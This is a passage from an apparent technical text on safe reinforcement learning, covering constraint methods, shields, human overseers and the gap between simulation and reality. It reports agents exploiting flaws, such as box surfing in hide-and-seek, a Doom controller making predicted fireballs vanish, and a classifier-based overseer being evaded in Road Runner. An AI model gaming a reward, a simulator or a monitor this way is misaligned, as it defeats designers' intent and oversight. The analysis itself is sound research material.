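But agents have trouble learning under strict limits. When the 2023 Safety Gym study set the limit to 0, training with Lagrange multipliers became unstable and the agents earned little reward. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) similarly reports that existing methods without a model of the environment often either fail to get violations close to zero or become too cautious to do the task well.

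### Keeping each new policy within the limit

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which aims to remove the lag. In each round, the algorithm uses recent experience to estimate how changing the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current one and have a predicted cost within the limit. It recalculates the penalty weight on cost from scratch each round, so the weight doesn't have to climb over many rounds. If a policy exceeds the limit and no small change can bring it back, the next update aims only to reduce cost.

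The prediction is reliable only for small changes, and Achiam and colleagues prove how wrong it can be:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this formula, $J_C$ is a discounted total without the factor 1 − γ. δ limits how far the policy may move, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 14, so a policy with a limit of 25 could reach 39 without contradicting the theorem.

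In its first tests, CPO did better than this worst case, holding the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks and close to it in the others. Later studies found larger overruns. According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024), CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit because its cost estimates are noisy and the limit affects an update only when the policy is already close to it.

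A log barrier starts to push back earlier. The agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) + \eta \log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big)$$

where η (eta) is a small positive number. As the cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. Its effect is the same as charging a price of $\eta/(d - J_C)$ for each unit of cost. For the can robot with η = 0.01, a rescue is priced at 0.1 cans when there are no rescues, 0.2 at 0.05 rescues per step, 1 at 0.09 and 10 at 0.099. The robot settles at about 0.087 rescues per step, where the price reaches 0.76. It collects slightly fewer cans than the limit would allow, and a smaller η narrows the gap.

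The logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit, so training has to start from a policy that is already safe, such as always recharging at low charge. Too large an update could also jump across the barrier. *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the policy network, a method of this type keeps every policy within the limit during learning, without a simulator or a model of the environment. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

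Keeping an agent safe throughout learning takes more data than ensuring only that its final policy is safe. The number of samples in Ni and Kamgarpour's bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, where ε is the tolerated shortfall in return, so halving that tolerance takes about 64 times as many samples. For the leading comparable method, which ensures safety only at the end, the factor is about 16.

C-TRPO, a method by Milosevic and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged and builds the barrier into how it measures the distance between two policies, so that any policy at the limit is infinitely far away. An update of bounded size therefore can't reach the limit. Because the barrier isn't part of the objective, it doesn't shift the best policy away from the limit as η does. In practice, C-TRPO has to estimate the distance from samples, so a policy can still cross the limit. If it does, C-TRPO switches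 to reducing cost alone.

*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) presents a method for agents that don't yet know where the safety limit lies. Each round solves a simpler problem whose solution is guaranteed to be closer to the set of safe policies, then trains the neural network to copy that solution. Mattick and colleagues prove that such a process converges to the safe set and report that it makes early training more stable. Policies can still be unsafe before the process converges, so the method suits a simulator better than a robot that must avoid even one accident.

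### Cost during training and cost at the end

A method can finish with a safe policy after a very unsafe training run. Milosevic and colleagues measure safety during training with cost regret, which adds up the amounts by which successive policies exceed the cost limit. If the limit is 25 and four successive policies have expected costs of 35, 30, 20 and 28, the cost regret is 10 + 5 + 0 + 3 = 18. The third policy adds 0 because staying under the limit doesn't offset the other policies' overruns.

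They compared ten methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They trained each method five times per task, for 10 million steps each time. The table shows four of the methods on two tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot earns reward for distance but incurs cost for moving too fast. In the second, a car drives in a circle and incurs cost for entering unsafe areas.

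| Method | Walking: return | Walking: final cost | Walking: cost regret | Car: return | Car: final cost | Car: cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier (TRPO-Lag) | 3,002 | 20.8 | 2,774 | 34.6 | 20.6 | 4,890 |
| CPO | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 | 29.8 | 23.1 | 2,247 |
| C-TRPO | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 | 30.3 | 21.7 | 1,466 |
| Fixed penalty (P3O) | 3,123 | 21.2 | 11 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 1,368 |

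On the walking task, the Lagrangian method and C-TRPO ended with similar costs, but the Lagrangian method's overruns during training were 11 times as large. The fixed penalty looks best on the walking task, but on the car task it kept costs down by earning almost no reward. No method had zero cost regret on both tasks. On a harder task, in which a car must press buttons, C-TRPO's final cost was 36.8, well above the customary limit of 25.

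Barrier methods also exceed their limits in practice. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier log-barrier method, IPO, on four walking tasks. It finished above the limit on three of them, with a cost of 505 against a limit of 465 in the worst case. Their own method replaces the logarithm near the limit with a straight line, so that the penalty stays finite and still pushes the policy back if it crosses the limit. This method finished within the limit on all four tasks. On the task with a simulated running cheetah, its final cost was 432 ± 16 against a limit of 450, while a Lagrangian method's was 515 ± 294. With a spread that wide, some of the Lagrangian runs were probably within the limit and others far above it.

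*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) compares three methods on Safety Gym, and only CERL kept its cost within the limit of 25 throughout training. CERL combines a log barrier with a learned model of the environment, and the model lets the agent estimate a policy's cost before trying it. CPO, another of the three methods, needed about 1.5 million of the 5 million training steps to get its cost under the limit. However, CERL's caution lowered its final performance on one of the tasks.

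### Overriding single actions

Most methods for limiting expected cost have no proven guarantee of safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 that learn by acting, and only one of them, DOPE, has such a guarantee. They also list eight methods that require every step to be safe, and seven of those have one. These seven guarantees depend on stronger assumptions about what the designer knows.

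A shield is the simplest way to protect every step. It checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that are unsafe. The can robot needs only one rule, which sends it to recharge whenever it tries to search at low charge. With this rule, the robot never needs a rescue, even if its policy is random. But whoever writes the rule has to know already that searching at low charge is dangerous.

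A shield for a moving robot needs a model of how the robot brakes. A robot with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ stops within

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 2 m/s with a deceleration of 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop. The shield lets the robot drive towards a wall until the wall is 1 m away, and then applies the brakes. If the shield checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 m between checks, so the shield should brake at 1.2 m.

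Now suppose the floor is wet and the robot has half the grip. It decelerates at 1 m/s² and needs 2 m to stop. A shield designed for a dry floor brakes 1 m from the wall, and the robot hits it at 1.4 m/s. The proof that the shield works is still valid, but only for a dry floor. A designer can plan for the worst grip instead, but then the robot must keep 2 m away from every wall, and it may not fit through a corridor that it could use safely when the floor is dry.

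Shields can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the agent keeps choosing to accelerate towards the wall and the shield keeps braking. If training credits the safe outcome to accelerating, the agent learns that accelerating near walls is harmless, and its policy is dangerous without the shield. Penalising each override encourages the agent to choose safe actions itself.

### Slowing down before the last moment

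A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It assigns each state a safety margin $h(s)$ that is at least zero in safe states. For the braking robot, the margin is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. Each action must then satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\, h(s_t)$$

where κ (kappa) is between 0 and 1. At 3 m from the wall and a speed of 2 m/s, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2 m. With κ = 0.25, the next action may reduce it to 1.5 m, the one after to 1.125 m, and so on. The margin can shrink for as long as the robot drives but can't become negative. If the agent proposes an action that would use up too much of it, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action, which may only mean driving a little more slowly.

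This works only if a permitted action always exists. On a dry floor one does, because full braking shortens the stopping distance as fast as the robot approaches the wall, so the margin stays constant. On the wet floor, the calculated stopping distance shrinks only half as fast as the real distance to the wall, so the margin falls even under full braking and the filter may have no permitted action left. Kushwaha and colleagues describe 2019 work by Cheng and colleagues that combined reinforcement learning with such functions to keep a robot's motors within their limits during learning.

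### Growing a region known to be safe

If no one can specify the dangers in advance, an agent may be able to map them from a safe starting point. It can do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses nearby measurements to predict a quantity at untested places and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The agent enters a place only if it would be safe even under a pessimistic prediction.

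Suppose a rover must avoid slopes above 25 degrees. The model predicts a slope of 15 degrees at two places, with a margin of error of 8 degrees at the first and 14 at the second. The rover can enter the first, where the slope is at most 23 degrees, but not the second, where it could be 29. Measurements at the first place may then reduce the margin of error at the second to 7 degrees, so that the rover can enter it too. The 2016 algorithm mentioned in the previous section works this way.

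*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) presents a method in which the agent first enlarges its safe region and then looks for reward inside it. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the agent stays safe and ends up with nearly the best reward. They tested the method on a simulation of Mars built from real observations. The agent may earn very little while it is enlarging the safe region, and it may explore areas that don't matter for the task. Calculating the safe region also becomes very hard when a state has many dimensions, as it does for a walking robot.

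The margins of error depend on an assumption about how smoothly the danger changes. A model built for gentle slopes may predict with high confidence that ground with a narrow crack in it is safe. It would fail in the same way on the cliff grid from the previous section.

Newer methods train neural networks to predict whether an agent can still stay safe from a given state. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes several of these methods and notes that they rarely give the policy a direction that would reduce future risk. These networks also need examples of states from which the agent could not stay safe, and a careful agent produces few of them.

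### A person who can block actions

A person can act as the shield when nobody can write a rule for it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would have led to a catastrophe, which the researchers had defined for each game. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

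The scheme prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where they were simple to recognise, and didn't slow the agent's learning. In Road Runner, where they were more complicated, it only reduced their number, because the agent found situations in which the classifier failed to recognise the danger. The classifier was in effect a proxy for the person's judgement, and training the agent against it exposed its errors, much as training against a learned reward exposes errors in the reward.

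The person has to watch for longer when dangerous actions are rarer. Suppose the classifier needs 1,000 examples of blocked actions and the person watches 15 steps per second. Collecting the examples takes just under two hours if the agent attempts something dangerous once every 100 steps, but about 185 hours if it does so once every 10,000 steps. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale to harder environments because it would need too much human labour. The person also has to react in time, which is easier in a game that the researchers can slow down than in a moving car.

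### Learning on a real race car

Most of these results come from simulators, where violations do no damage. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already meets the cost limit, in this case one trained in a simulator. The agent tries new behaviour and switches back to the cautious policy before the cost can exceed the limit.

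SOOPER decides when to hand over to the cautious policy by adding the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost that policy would still incur after the agent's next action. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4, and there is no discounting. A forecast of 5 brings the total to 9, so the agent may act. A forecast of 7 brings it to 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The forecast comes from a group of neural networks that predict how the car moves. It rises where the networks disagree, so the agent gets less freedom in unfamiliar situations.

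The agent practises in this learned model between drives. A practice run ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives only the reward the cautious policy is expected to earn from there. This encourages the agent to find routes that are faster but still safe enough to avoid a handover.

Over five training runs on the real car, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the cautious one. In simulation, SOOPER was the only one of four methods whose highest recorded cost during training stayed within the limit on every task.

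The race-car results give the average cost after each round of learning, not the number of tyre hits, so they don't show how often individual drives went wrong. There were also only five runs. Even if each stayed within the limit, the calculation from the previous section would allow up to a 45% chance that another run breaks it. The proof behind SOOPER requires the cautious policy to be safe from every state in which it might take over. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees for particular dangerous states to future work.

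### Is the cost function just another proxy?

Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping cost separate from reward stops an agent from earning reward through harmful behaviour, and so prevents reward hacking. This is true only of harm that the cost function measures, so the problem of specification moves from the reward to the cost. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost whenever its front bumper touches something. Reversing into people incurs no cost, so a robot that is faster in reverse can knock them over while staying within its cost limit.

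When an agent can earn more reward by taking more risk, training also pushes its policy to the cost limit, where errors in the estimated cost matter most. Among policies whose estimated cost is just within the limit, training favours those with high rewards, and some of these meet the limit only because their cost is underestimated. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and a good reason to set the limit below the harm that the designer could accept.

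Yet a limit is often easier to get right than a penalty. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work by Roy and colleagues showing that constraints are often a more natural way to specify a task, especially a complex one. Suppose the can robot's designer chose a fixed penalty of 1 per rescue, which is enough to make the robot recharge. If the office becomes busier and every search finds twice as many cans, the penalty must exceed 1.52 to deter the robot, so it goes back to searching at low charge. A limit of 0.1 rescues per step allows the same rate of rescues however busy the office is.

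Constraints are therefore most useful when designers can identify and measure a harm but can't say how much reward to give up to avoid it. They don't help with harm that nobody has listed, such as the strain that the tokamak controller caused.

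## Why policies trained in simulation fail outside it

Exploring in a simulator avoids real damage, but a policy that works there may fail on the real machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world, both in how states follow one another and in what the sensors report. The performance gap is the difference that this makes to one policy's return:

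$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

Every simulator has a reality gap, but the gap does not always make a policy perform worse in the real world. For example, if a simulator shows a building's walls in the wrong colour, the error won't affect a robot that navigates by touch.

### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues list many separate causes. The table gives an example of each main kind.

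| Source | What the simulator typically assumes | What happens on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at points and obey a simple friction rule | Surfaces deform and friction changes with speed, so an object slips out of the gripper |
| Motors | A motor delivers the requested torque at once | Torque drops with battery voltage, so a fast movement falls short |
| Delay | Messages arrive immediately | Late or lost messages make the robot freeze or jerk |
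| Sensors | Errors are random, with a fixed spread | A depth camera gets less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects |
| Images | The camera is ideal | Lens flare and distortion change what the policy sees |
| Events left out | Parts never wear out or heat up | A worn joint starts to vibrate |

Some of these errors come from an incorrect parameter value, such as a friction coefficient, and better measurements can correct them. Others come from a missing mechanism. For example, an object simulated as rigid won't bend, whatever its friction coefficient.

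A policy trained in a detailed simulator can still fail on a real robot because of one careless assumption in the simulator. In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) wanted a Baxter robot to turn a tool in its gripper to a chosen angle by swinging its arm and loosening its fingers. Baxter is a fairly cheap robot that sacrifices speed and precision for safe, smooth motion. Policies trained in V-REP, a simulator with a reputation for high fidelity, failed completely on the robot, and the tool swung in random directions or fell. They failed because V-REP oversimplified how the robot carries out commands.

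The researchers then wrote a much simpler simulator, but added random delays of up to 10% to the robot's actions and 10% noise to the friction. Policies trained in this simulator succeeded in about 93% of 30 trials with the tool it modelled, and about 83% of 30 trials with a tool of a different material. The noise may have helped as much as the more realistic delays, since it forces a policy to cope with variation. Varying a simulator at random in this way is called domain randomisation, which the next section discusses.

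### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value can differ between two models of the same task. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|V_{\text{real}}(\pi) - V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V$ is the total discounted reward, not multiplied by 1 − γ. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the simulator's rewards, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in its transition probabilities, measured in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states).

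Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are exact and $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01. No policy can earn more than 100 points in total, and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5 points. An L1 distance of 0.01 means that half a percent of the probability is in the wrong place, because the distance counts it once where it is missing and once where it is extra. The lemma therefore does not rule out that a simulator that is 99.5% right at every step could misjudge a policy by almost half of the maximum total reward.

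The true worst case is somewhat better. The usual proof of the lemma lets another half percent go wrong at every step, even after the two models have already diverged. Lobel and Parr avoid this double counting and prove that the largest possible difference is exactly

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

With the same numbers, this is 33.1 points. A robot with only two states, standing and fallen, can reach it. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step while standing and can never get up after a fall. Its value is 100 in a simulator where it never falls, but 66.9 in reality if it has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step.

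A designer usually cares more about whether training in the simulator produces a good policy than about one policy's score. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator, once deployed, falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound for a single policy.

### Why training finds the errors

The falling robot is an extreme case because it spends all its time in the state that the simulator gets wrong, and the error always hides the worst possible outcome. Most policies spend much of their time in states that the simulator gets about right, and some of the errors they encounter cancel out.

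Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, gives a version of the lemma that takes this into account. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, and leaving out a term for approximation error, it is

$$|V_{\text{real}}(\pi) - V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} \eta_\pi(s,a)\, d(s,a)$$

Here $\eta_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy visits the state-action pair $(s,a)$ in one episode, and $d(s,a)$ is how much the simulator's error at that pair changes the expected later reward. Errors at pairs the policy never visits have no effect.

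The can robot shows what happens when training chooses the policy. The only error in the simulator from the first section was that searching at low charge drained the battery too rarely.

| Policy | Return in the simulator | Real return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Search at high charge, wait at low | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Search at high charge, recharge at low | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |
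| Choose at random | 1.27 | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| Always search | 1.65 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

An engineer who tested the simulator with any of the first three policies would find no errors. Training picks the last one because the simulator's error makes it look best. Optimisation selects for errors in a proxy reward in the same way, which makes the proxy less reliable as optimisation continues.

Simulator errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. These errors are harder to discover because a robot may never try a route that the simulator underrates, whereas it soon exposes an overrated route by trying it. Jiang describes a grid in which the only way to the reward is through a single gate in a row of obstacles, but the simulator shows the gate as closed. Only one state-action pair is wrong, yet no policy can reach the reward in the simulator, so the agent has to find the gate by testing the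 obstacles one by one in the real world.

### When the policy depends on the error

In passive mismatch, a policy loses return outside the simulator even though it gained nothing from the simulator's errors. If a real floor is slightly more slippery than the simulated one, a walking robot will stumble more often, but walking is still the right plan. In simulator exploitation, the policy earns reward from an error, so its plan stops making sense once someone corrects the error. The Baxter policies fall somewhere between the two, since swinging the tool was a sound plan but the timing depended on unrealistically precise control.

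In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among simulated walls, boxes and ramps, and found a clear case of exploitation. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

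Once the researchers had stopped the hiders from running away across an endless field, each team kept finding answers to the other's strategy:

- After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters out of boxes.
- After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
- After 10 million more, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers began pushing a box up to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The researchers had let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent holding on to the box beneath it could move the box too, which a person standing on a real crate can't do.

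The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders also found they could force a ramp through the wall and out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. This exploit relied on a fault in how the physics engine handled contact, whereas box surfing came from the researchers' design of the agents' movement.

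Nobody planned to run these policies on real robots, so the exploits did no harm. But a team that stopped training after 300 million episodes would not have seen the surfing and might have concluded that its simulator was sound.

### The monsters that stopped firing

Some simulators, called learned simulators or world models, are neural networks trained to predict what happens next, with no hand-written physics. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a scenario in the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

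In "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller using only these predictions and tested it in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Movement has neither effect in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that made the predictions more favourable.

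Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to exploit by raising its temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. The table gives the average and spread of scores across games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
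| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A policy that moves at random scores 210 in the real game. Policies trained at the lowest temperatures did no better there, despite almost perfect scores in the simulator. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator had so little randomness that it never predicted a fireball, whatever the agent did. The controller failed in the real game because it never learned to dodge, rather than because it exploited the simulator.

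At a temperature of 1.15, the real game was easier than the simulator, and the policy scored higher there than in training. Too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from, and the real score was lower at 1.30. The gap between simulated and real scores was smallest at 1.30, at 21 points, but the policy trained at 1.15 survived much longer in the real game. A policy can perform badly even when the simulator predicts its score well. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing policies in the real game, which is easy with Doom, but similar tests on a robot are expensive.

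### A legged robot that had never seen a fall

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) tested a published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator's developers had released a trained model and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained new versions on the recording, and trained walking policies inside them.

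Singh built a separate physics model of the robot by hand and used it in place of real hardware. The developers' own policy walked well in this model, falling in only 1 of 80 episodes, so the model was at least good enough for a competent policy to walk in.

In the first test, policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes, though they had fallen in at most 0.2% of episodes inside those simulators. Their predicted returns were 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the developers' released model. That policy fell in only 10% of the test episodes.

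The recording explains much of this. None of its 10,000 time steps shows a fall, so a network trained on it has no examples of falling. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy. In terms of Jiang's bound, the simulators were accurate at the pairs the recorded robot visited, but training produced policies that visited other pairs.

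More data was not enough to fix this. Singh generated 6 million time steps in the physics model, including clumsy and random movement, and trained new simulators from scratch. One of them predicted the physics model better than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the developers' policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of the predicted episodes. Singh attributes part of the problem to mistakes in how these simulators scaled their inputs and to too little training.

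Singh then took the released simulator, which did produce walking policies, and briefly trained copies of it on data from the physics model. All 18 copies Singh tested predicted 1 and 8 steps ahead more accurately than the original, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk properly. Twenty small updates at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure.

The 18 copies of the simulator were more accurate at short predictions, but only 2 improved at predicting 100 steps ahead, which is how far the simulator has to predict when a policy trains in it. Singh could not show that the 100-step error predicts which simulators produce walking policies either. The policies may also have failed for a reason other than exploiting the simulator's errors. Training subtracts a penalty wherever the simulator's five prediction heads disagree, and in most of the copies they disagreed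 more while the robot walked. The penalty may therefore have been too large for the policies to learn to walk. Singh raises this explanation but has not tested it.

The most useful check was to run the developers' policy in each simulator and see how well it walked. This ranked the simulators much better than the 8-step error did. But it requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator won't have. It may also measure little more than how much each copy differed from the original.

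The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the policies had little training. Even the best policies fell in at least about a third of episodes in the main test. The audit is good evidence that short-range accuracy can mislead, but it doesn't show how often learned simulators fail on real robots.

### Training a simulator against its worst policy

Policies trained in a simulator can expose its errors, which engineers can then correct. Jiang analyses a simple method in which the agent repeatedly runs the simulator's best policy in the real world, records what happens, and corrects the simulator wherever it has enough data. The number of real episodes needed depends on the number of state-action pairs that are seriously wrong, not the total number of pairs. But the method can find only errors that the current best policy runs into. If the simulator wrongly shows a gate as closed,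 that policy may never try the gate, so the error goes uncorrected and the method no longer guarantees a good policy.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose looking for errors deliberately. Developers usually train a learned simulator to make its average prediction as accurate as possible. Dann and colleagues instead aim for the simulator $\hat M$ whose largest error about any policy's value is as small as possible:

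$$\min_{\hat M}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

$M$ is the real world. The formula describes a game in which one player chooses the policy for which the simulator's error is largest, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. A simulator can omit irrelevant detail, such as static on a background television, without increasing the error.

Searching through all policies for the worst one is impractical, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An agent acts in the real world, and its reward at each step is the distance between what the simulator predicts and what really happens. They prove that

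$$\max_{\pi}\, \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big| \;\le\; \gamma\, L\, V^*_{\text{err}}$$

where $V^*_{\text{err}}$ is the highest return that such an error-seeking agent can get, and $L$ limits how fast a policy's predicted value changes from one state to a nearby one. Suppose that a policy's value changes by at most 2 points per metre, and that the best error-seeking agent collects 0.5 metres of discounted prediction error. With γ = 0.99, the simulator then misjudges no policy by more than 0.99 points.

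In each round of the algorithm, a network called a critic learns to tell real next states from predicted ones, which shows where the simulator is wrong. The error-seeking policy then collects more data there, and the simulator trains on that data. This only partly meets the original aim, because the policy also earns reward for finding errors that don't affect the task.

In five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in regions where the physics changes sharply, such as where a foot meets the ground. In the pendulum task, error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the standard simulator trained only on initial data, which contained few examples from these regions.

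In a second experiment, Dann and colleagues gave each method a million steps in the "real" task, which was again a simulation, to build a simulator. They then trained a new policy using only that simulator. Policies trained in their method's simulators came close to the best possible return in all four tasks, while those trained in a standard simulator, built from data that a reward-seeking agent had collected, failed in three.

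The data would be much harder to collect on a real robot. The accuracy tests relied on starting from any chosen state, which isn't possible with a real robot. If the simulator's training data includes no falls, an agent rewarded for finding the simulator's errors also has an incentive to make the robot fall.

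## Moving robot policies from simulation to hardware

Engineers can make a simulator more like the robot, or they can train a policy that works despite the remaining differences. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both, then testing the policy on the robot, correcting the simulator and training again.

### Measuring the robot

In system identification, engineers estimate a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real machine. They record the commands they send to the robot and the motion that follows, and replay the same commands in the simulator. They then adjust friction, mass, delay and other parameters until the two motions agree. One measure of the disagreement is the replay error:

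$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the recording.

Suppose a wheeled robot locks its wheels when its speed sensor reads 2 m/s, then slides 0.51 m. A simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.5 predicts only 0.41 m. The true coefficient could be 0.4, or the sensor could be wrong and the robot actually moving at 2.24 m/s. Timing the slide can distinguish the two, because it lasts 0.51 seconds in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The difference matters on a ramp, where a parked robot starts to slide at about 22 degrees if the coefficient is 0.4 and at 27 degrees if it is 0.5.

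Software can also build much of a simulation from camera images. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI model that controlled a four-legged Spot robot with an arm. The model built a simulated copy of a pedal bin and practised balancing the simulated robot on three legs. It then had the real robot step on the bin's pedal and drop a soda can inside.

Designers can also avoid relying on things that simulators model poorly. A policy that uses depth images usually transfers better than one that uses colour images, which are hard to render realistically. Slow movements depend less on exact motor delays than fast ones. Many designers penalise abrupt changes in commands, which real motors can't follow.

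### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation replaces one simulator with a whole range of them. At the start of each practice episode, the program draws a new set of parameters ξ (xi), such as friction, mass, delay and lighting, from a distribution $p$ that the designers chose. Training then maximises the average return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\,J_\xi(\pi)\,\big]$$

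where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's return in the simulator with parameters ξ. None of these simulators has to match the real robot exactly, as long as the policy can treat the robot as one more variation.

Too much variation in the simulation makes a policy overly cautious. For example, a walking robot that can't tell what it is standing on might stay upright at up to 2 m/s on rubber but only 0.5 m/s on ice. Its reward is its speed in m/s, or −2 if it falls, and half of the simulated floors are ice. Walking at 2 m/s then earns an average reward of 0, while walking at 0.5 m/s earns 0.5, so the best policy is to walk at 0.5 m/s even on rubber.

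| Policy | Reward on rubber | Reward on ice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk at 0.5 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always walk at 2 m/s | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Recognise the floor and adjust | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A policy that cannot recognise the floor does best by walking at 0.5 m/s everywhere. If the real robot only works on rubber, the designer has given up three quarters of its speed with no benefit. If the designer instead reduces ice to 30% of the training floors, walking at 2 m/s averages 0.8, so the best policy walks fast and falls on every icy floor.

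The choice of ranges therefore matters a lot, and some methods choose them automatically. OpenAI used such a method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. It started with narrow ranges and widened them whenever the policy did well. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and neural networks trained entirely in simulation had to make the turns without dropping the cube. In ten attempts at the hardest kind of scramble, which takes 26 face turns, the best policy got at least halfway six times and finished twice. With so few attempts, its true rate of finishing could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

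Other methods estimate the ranges for the simulator's parameters from recordings of the real robot. In adversarial training, a second agent looks for disturbances that make the policy fail, so training concentrates on the hardest conditions instead of average ones. This makes a policy more robust but can also make it more cautious.

### Replacing the ideal motor

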